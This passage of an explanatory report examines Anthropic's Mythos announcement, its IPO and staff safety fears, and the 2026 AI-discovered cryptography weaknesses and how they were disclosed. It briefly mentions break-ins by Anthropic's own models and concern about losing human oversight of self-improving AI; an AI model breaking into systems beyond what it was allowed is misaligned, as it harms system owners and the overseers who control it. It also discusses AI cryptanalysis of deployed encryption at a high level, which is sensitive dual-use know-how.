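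Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then rose by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third. Explanations for the slower growth again concerned the products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed complaints about how Fable retained customers' data, the poor reception of several Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. This relatively weak quarter for the company was also full of alarming news about AI, including break-ins by Anthropic's own models.

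The November share price is just as hard to interpret. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. By November 28 its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). News that staff feared their own unreleased models came out during those days, but here too only the timing suggests that danger puts investors off, and many investors were already worried about an AI bubble.

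### Restricted access and security companies

Requests for access are the most direct sign that the Mythos announcement created demand. American agencies, the Treasury and a Chinese think tank all asked for the model, at least some of them because they had heard what it could do. But Anthropic decided how many organizations to admit, so the size of Project Glasswing is a poor measure of how many wanted to join. Free credits would also have attracted some organizations that wouldn't have paid.

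In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the programme one day after it confidentially filed for its IPO, as LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing* pointed out. The timing helped the company look responsible and sought after. But Anthropic had been trying to admit more organizations since April, when the White House objected.

Customers have been less enthusiastic about the precautions that come with a dangerous model. In September Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. They apparently wanted the abilities that made the models dangerous without the inconvenience, which suggests that capability attracts customers more than danger does.

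Security companies' share prices are another possible measure, because they react to news within minutes. To isolate an announcement's effect, economists compare a share's movement with the one they would expect from the wider market that day. Suppose a security company's shares normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If they fall by 6% on a day when the market falls by 1%, the news may account for the other 4.8 percentage points.

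A fall in security companies' share prices would suggest that investors expected AI to take business from those companies. A rise would suggest that investors expected more attacks, and so more spending on protection. Either reaction would be evidence that investors believed the announcement, but not that Anthropic had gained from it.

### Recruits who came and staff who left

Fear of dangerous AI has helped Anthropic recruit since its founding in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the company's seven founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. She writes that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community because of that founding mission. This was five years before Mythos, so it is evidence about the company's reputation, not about any one announcement.

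The best-known figures on moves between laboratories don't show why engineers moved. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also found that Anthropic kept about 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Safety may have attracted some of these engineers, but so may the work, the pay or the prospect of a rising share price.

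Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The figure is a poor measure of retention, because a company that doubles its staff in nine months has a median tenure of nine months even if nobody leaves. But it implies that about half the staff, or 2,500 people, have joined since February 2026. Mythos surely drew some of them. Anthropic also had far more money to hire with, though, and an approaching IPO that would make many employees millionaires, as Palazzolo describes in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*.

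A survey of new staff could help separate these motives, especially if it also covered people who turned down an offer. A company could also compare how often safety researchers and other engineers accepted its offers before and after April. If the announcement attracted people worried about danger, the acceptance rate should have risen more among safety researchers.

A reputation for building dangerous models may also drive away some of the people Anthropic's reputation for caution once attracted. Several researchers at leading AI companies quit or went public with their fears in February 2026, two months before the announcement (Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". On the day of the IPO he spoke to more than 100 protesters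 outside the company's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal catastrophe.

Other worried employees have stayed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new models, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

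These accounts make it harder to dismiss the companies' warnings as a sales pitch, since the employees spoke anonymously and would probably lose money if their employers stopped releasing models. The accounts are still weak evidence about the models. Readers can't tell how many employees share the fear or what tests it is based on, and people who work on a technology may overestimate its power.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

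Almost everyone at an AI company gains when outsiders believe its models are powerful. An employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of Anthropic had shares worth $3.8 million at the February valuation and $9.65 million at the May valuation, ignoring dilution by new shares. Early investors gained in the same proportion. An employee may sincerely believe a model is dangerous and still know that news of the danger is good for the share price.

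The same fact can serve as both a warning and an advertisement. In a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May. Anthropic presented this as a reason to worry about losing human oversight, but a manager choosing a programming tool could read it as a recommendation for Claude.

Altman also had something to gain, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers and was preparing its own IPO. If he persuaded people that Mythos was mostly marketing, OpenAI would look less far behind.

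Anthropic's founders have unusual freedom to act on their warnings. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders if they decide to withhold a profitable model. This makes a promise of restraint more believable, but the founders also can't easily blame shareholders if they break it.

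### Marks of a sincere warning

Since motives are hard to observe, outsiders can look at how a company makes its claim and what it does afterwards.

| Mark | What to look for | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | testers may publish failures as well as successes | British testers published both; partners at first had to keep some findings confidential |
| Error bounds | an error rate or range, with the size of the sample | contractors checked 198 reports; the system card gave no count of zero-days |
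| Corrections | the company lowers its own figures in public | Anthropic cut several totals in November because of duplicate reports |
| Costs borne | the company gives up money it could have earned | nine weeks without general sales, at an unknown cost |
| Consistency | investors hear the same warning as governments and the public | disputed |

Outside testing deserves the most weight because a company can't easily fake it. Corrections are also informative when they make the company's achievement look smaller, as Anthropic's did. Costs are harder to judge, since a company may have had another reason to accept them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, has cost it government business and could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. This is evidence that the company will lose business over some of its principles, but the dispute was about how the military could use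 its models, not about Mythos.

Roughly a third of Anthropic's IPO prospectus concerns risks to the business, and the company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. Both could be right, because Nolan was comparing the prospectus with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

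Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is a poor sign of sincerity. The brevity that Mowshowitz noticed is more revealing, because Anthropic would have had good reason to say more about extinction if it had believed that fear of it attracted investors.

A disclosure can show signs of both promotion and candor. In August Anthropic disclosed that it was using a stronger internal system, Model 2, which it had no plans to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Outsiders couldn't test the model, and claiming to have a secret model better than anything on sale is good advertising. But Anthropic also said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, which a company trying only to impress investors would probably have left out.

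## The 2026 cryptography findings: a weakness announced without its method

On December 2, 2026, the American government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography people already rely on. It did not name the affected systems or the method. The announcement is the closest real test so far of what happens when people learn that something is possible but not how to do it. Earlier in the year, companies had released two other cryptography results in very different ways.

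### HAWK: the whole attack at once

HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, machines that could one day solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American cryptography standards, was considering HAWK when Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness that experts had missed in two years of review. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

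Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers say a system has *n* bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^*n* steps, so each lost bit halves the attacker's work. The attack reduced the smallest test version of HAWK from about 64 bits to 38, making it about 67 million times easier to break.

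Anthropic could safely publish the method because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything yet. HAWK's designers needed the details to check the claim, and they could eliminate the problem in a day by abandoning the scheme. None of this applies to cryptography already built into browsers, bank cards and telephones.

### Proving a result without showing it

In 2026 Google researchers produced a more dangerous result, an estimate of how large a quantum computer would have to be to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most secure websites as well as bitcoin. Google reportedly withheld the design behind the estimate and published a zero-knowledge proof that the design exists.

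A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and Ben, who is colour-blind, thinks they are identical. Ben holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still can't tell which is red.

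A company can do much the same with a secret program. It publishes a hash of the program, as Anthropic did with its documents about unpatched flaws, and uses the hash to select 10,000 test problems, so that it can't choose easy ones. It then publishes a proof that the hashed program is no larger than the company says and solved every problem. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the program. A program that failed 1% of the time would pass all 10,000 tests with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44, so a company couldn't cheat even by trying billions of versions.

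This is mainly useful when an attack is too expensive to carry out or needs a machine that nobody has built. If a company could already carry out the attack, outsiders could create a new key and ask the company to recover it.

A company that publishes a zero-knowledge proof can hide its method, but it still has to state which system its program attacks and roughly how much computing the attack needs. Both facts would help a rival decide whether to start searching for a similar attack. This may be one reason no company published such a proof in December.

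### A gap in the papers, then rumours

In October, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by an unreleased model. Birch noticed that the list of 376 papers included no cryptography, a gap like the one Flerov noticed in 1942. He asked why a company whose AI could break important codes would tell anyone.

The lack of cryptography results was probably not an accident. If cryptography normally accounted for 1% of such results, a list of 376 would have only about a 2% chance of including none. But OpenAI could have either withheld cryptography results or never given its model any cryptography problems, and the list would look the same either way.

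Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, accepted the gap as evidence but gave a reason for doubt. Many of the famous AI results proved statements that mathematicians already believed, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Proofs of this kind don't break a code, because an attack needs a new idea.

By late November people with inside knowledge were dropping hints. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that several reliable sources had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding cryptographic "bombshells" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees. Some people falsely claimed that AI had broken RSA, the oldest widely used form of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely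 without first sharing a secret.

On November 30 the rumours seemed to get a harmless explanation when Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, new algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack two of these standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic had shown the results to a new panel of outside experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before publication. The panel calculated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 steps even against the weakest versions of the standards, which is more than any conceivable computer could perform.

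Two days later it became clear that there was something else.

### One week of statements

| Date | Who | What they made public |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | a theoretical attack on lattice systems, with its method |
| December 2 | the National Security Agency (NSA) | AI companies' discoveries affect some systems in use; move to post-quantum cryptography immediately |
| December 2 | the NSA and two other agencies | no "immediate and widespread threat" |
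| December 2 | eight technology companies | support for a faster move, without details |
| December 3 | NIST | a short statement that names no algorithms |
| December 3 | Google's Chrome team | a date for rejecting one common type of key |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | each had found weaknesses; methods and dates of discovery withheld |

The NSA, which breaks codes and protects American government systems, addressed its warning to the owners and suppliers of national security systems. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare". In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, the eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice in only two sentences.

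On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, the public faced no immediate threat and the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers.

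*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported the next day that private talks had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were advancing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Working out the target

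Outsiders with no access to the findings took about a day to infer which family of systems was probably affected. They compared what the NSA had told people to replace with what it had told them they could keep.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) on the day of the warning. He pointed out that the NSA had told operators to look for algorithms missing from its two approved lists, and that its examples included every elliptic curve except two large ones. The examples therefore covered all the most common curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519, which use numbers of about 256 bits.

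The examples did not include RSA. The NSA accepted RSA with long keys, or the larger curve P-384, as a temporary measure for organizations that couldn't adopt the new algorithms immediately. Another item on the list, a more specialized kind of cryptography, also mostly uses curves of about 256 bits. Valsorda concluded that curves of this size were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.

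He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The NSA attributed the news to AI companies and mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, and without such progress a better quantum attack would hardly be a pressing threat. The agency's haste was another clue. It now allowed a combination of old and new algorithms that it had previously advised against, apparently because that combination was the most widely available.

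Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reached the same conclusion the next morning, partly by quoting Valsorda. Schneier was at first puzzled by the NSA's advice. Cryptographers have studied the post-quantum algorithms for less time than the old ones, so he would have expected AI to damage the new ones more. A weakness specific to elliptic curves would explain why the agency wanted people to switch anyway. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he didn't know the details.

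In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin also took the continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem that protects RSA. A rival could use this kind of reasoning to decide where not to look for weaknesses.

These are all inferences, and some experts thought the omissions proved little. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade earlier. Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026) similarly argues that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving another off the list doesn't mean it is unsafe. Copying the old list into a new warning would have produced many of the same omissions.

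Google's action the next day is stronger evidence, because it was new and came from a company that had taken part in the talks. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by organizations called certification authorities. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256. Visitors to a site that still depended on such a key would see a full-page warning. Google is unlikely to cause website owners so much trouble because of an outdated list. The precaution gave outsiders a clue to the problem, as the Linux developers' hurried repairs had before the Meltdown disclosure.

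Anyone trying to reproduce the findings therefore knew where to look almost as soon as the weakness was officially confirmed. In 2008, outsiders in a similar position took 13 days to produce a public method for exploiting the DNS flaw. By December 5, rumours of the attack had grown more specific (Cook, 2026, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*), but int08h had written the day before that no public paper explained what was wrong with P-256.

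### Broken, but not an immediate threat

The official messages sounded contradictory partly because cryptographers call a system "broken" when an attack takes fewer steps than the system's designers promised, even if nobody could carry out the attack.

Cryptographers had estimated the strength of P-256 at 128 bits. If a new attack reduced that to 108 bits, it would be a million times faster than the best earlier attack, and experts would rightly call the curve broken. But a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 10 million years to recover one key. At 80 bits, the same machine would need two weeks. The 108-bit and 80-bit figures are illustrative, since the companies haven't said how much strength any system has lost.

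A finding between those extremes would justify both of the government's messages. Valsorda suggested that "immediate and widespread" might mean only a few organizations had the resources to carry out the attack for now, which fits what the companies reportedly told officials about computing power. People responsible for state secrets would then have to act, while most individuals could wait for their software to update.

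The change is also more urgent for information that has to stay secret longer. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when a better method or a cheaper machine arrives. If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the hospital replaces its encryption in 2030, an attack that becomes practical before 2050 will expose some of them. Bellovin noted that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, but he was less worried about anyone reading his Amazon purchases that far in the future.

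The public messages did little to explain these differences. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. A technician who believed him would have decided against using RSA as a temporary measure, although the NSA had just accepted it as one. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, whose standards civilians follow, had said almost nothing. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

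The lattice papers made the confusion worse. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to Anthropic's publication two days earlier. Readers could easily have concluded that AI had weakened the new standards, and so put off adopting them, when the government wanted faster adoption. Anthropic and OpenAI corrected this impression only on December 5. By then, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) had reported that experts were trying to reassure businesses that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

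Withholding the method hindered defenders as well as attackers. Publishing the full technical details would have been dangerous, but the NSA could have named the curves it was worried about. Experts guessed them within a day anyway, while smaller organizations without a cryptographer had to choose between conflicting interpretations.

### New deadlines

Governments and companies had been planning for years to replace RSA and elliptic curves because of quantum computers. Only some of the deadlines in force in December were a response to the new findings.

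| Who | What | Deadline | Set after the findings became public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national security agencies | new purchases must use post-quantum algorithms | January 1, 2027 | no |
| Chrome | reject authorities' keys that use P-256 | March 15, 2027 | yes |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | move their own systems | first half of 2027 | yes |
| Google | move its own systems | 2029 | no |
| Federal agencies | complete the move | 2030, previously 2035 | no |

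Anthropic and OpenAI had previously expected to finish rebuilding their security "several years out", but now plan to do it in a few months. Because the faster schedule takes engineers away from products, it supports their claim to have found something serious in deployed systems.

But these companies, like Google, knew about the findings before the public did and would probably have sped up without any announcement. A better test of the announcement's effect is how organizations that had only the public statements respond, and few of those could have approved a budget within four days, let alone published a date.

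The announcement may still have been necessary for Google's plan. A private warning works well for a few large companies, but a browser maker can't reject a common type of key without telling every affected website, and people will then ask why.

Martin reports that one of the new algorithms already keeps about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare secret, usually in combination with an older algorithm. Replacing the signatures that prove a website's identity is harder, because a visitor is exposed to forgery as long as the browser accepts any vulnerable key. Valsorda therefore advised switching to the new algorithms for secrecy first, and preparing to replace signatures as soon as software allowed it.

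### Bitcoin investors react

Bitcoin owners approve payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so someone who could recover a key could steal the coins it controls. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low as news of the NSA's warning spread, according to Constantin (2026), in *Prince*. The timing suggests that some investors accepted the experts' guess about elliptic curves. But the price may already have been falling for a long time, and without hourly prices, nobody can say how much of the fall the warning caused.

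A smaller event looks more like a direct response. On December 3, hours after the warning, four bitcoin wallets inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer, more secure types of address, according to a CoinDesk article quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). If the rightful owners moved the coins, they were protecting them based on an informed guess and the news that a weakness existed. Four wallets are too few to show how most owners reacted, though, and many owners of old wallets have lost their keys and can't move anything.

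### Whether to stop looking

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to stop working on cryptography, except for a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks before the announcement, and before the rumours began. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. He reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

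OpenAI imposed its own limits, perhaps in response to that request. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to a report in The Information that int08h quotes. He warned that such a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The report appeared on November 30, two days before the government's announcement. The instruction was meant to reduce the danger, but the report of it also publicized the models' capability, since OpenAI would have had little reason to forbid the work if its models were bad at it.

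Schneier thought that stopping would help for a few months, until open-weight models caught up. That is a short time compared with a move that federal agencies don't expect to complete until 2030. But it would cover much of the time when Anthropic, OpenAI and Chrome plan to make their most urgent changes, so it could be quite valuable to them.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the foundations of cryptography. She accepted that companies should be careful about when and how they disclose a weakness in a deployed system, but she objected to restricting the research itself, because people trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also doubted that governments could confine mathematical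 discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement but did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened the safeguards that stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. Their customers will therefore find it harder to do research that the companies still want to do themselves.

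Goldwasser's argument is strongest for the post-quantum standards. The internet is about to depend on them, so finding any serious weakness before the move is complete would be valuable. OpenAI's instruction reportedly covered lattice problems, which researchers need to study to test those standards. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers supported their security, and a complete halt would have prevented that work too.

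Her argument is weaker against the officials' fear of theft. She was mostly considering adversaries who make the discovery themselves, and a pause in America wouldn't stop them. But an adversary who can't yet make the discovery could steal a finished attack, and a laboratory that never developed one would have nothing to steal. A company can reduce this danger by stopping once it has established that a system is weaker than expected, instead of refining the attack until it is practical to use.

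The NSA's proposal for a small supervised team is meant to keep the checking while limiting how many people know the results. Its main drawback is that the NSA also reads foreign communications, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. Birch recalls that in 1917 British intelligence decrypted a German telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States, then arranged a cover story so that the Germans would keep using the same code. In 2026 the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei. But outsiders can't tell whether it would do so every time, and int08h points out that in the 1980s the agency sought a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication.

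### Has anyone else found it?

As of December 6, nobody outside the companies and governments involved was publicly known to have rediscovered the findings. This is weak evidence that nobody had. Only four days had passed since the official announcement. A foreign government or criminal group that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and an honest researcher might report the result privately instead of publishing it.

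Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, both found the weakness before it was publicly announced, and Google was making progress on similar mathematics. This is evidence that others may find it without help from the announcement. But the companies may have heard rumours about each other, so the discoveries weren't necessarily independent.

How much the news could have raised the risk of rediscovery depends on how high that risk already was. Suppose ten other teams have suitable models, and each would have had a 10% chance of finding a weakness by the middle of 2027 without hearing anything. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the announcement and the guesses about elliptic curves doubled each team's chance, the total would rise to 89%, but defenders would have needed to hurry in either case. If each team's chance had been only 1% beforehand, doubling it would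 raise the total from 10% to 18%, and the news would account for nearly half of the danger.

Nobody outside the companies can yet tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. The companies have withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't calculate the replication lag. They also haven't confirmed that elliptic curves are affected, said how much computing an attack would need or revealed whether they found the same weakness. Learning that the discoveries came close together, or that an attack needs little computing, would alone encourage rivals, so the companies have a good reason to keep these facts secret for now.

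Some of the answers may come out once the old systems are retired and the companies can publish their methods. Researchers who had already found the same weakness could then prove it, if they had published hash commitments at the time. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to come forward, so even a complete list of such claims would give only a minimum for the number of teams that had succeeded.
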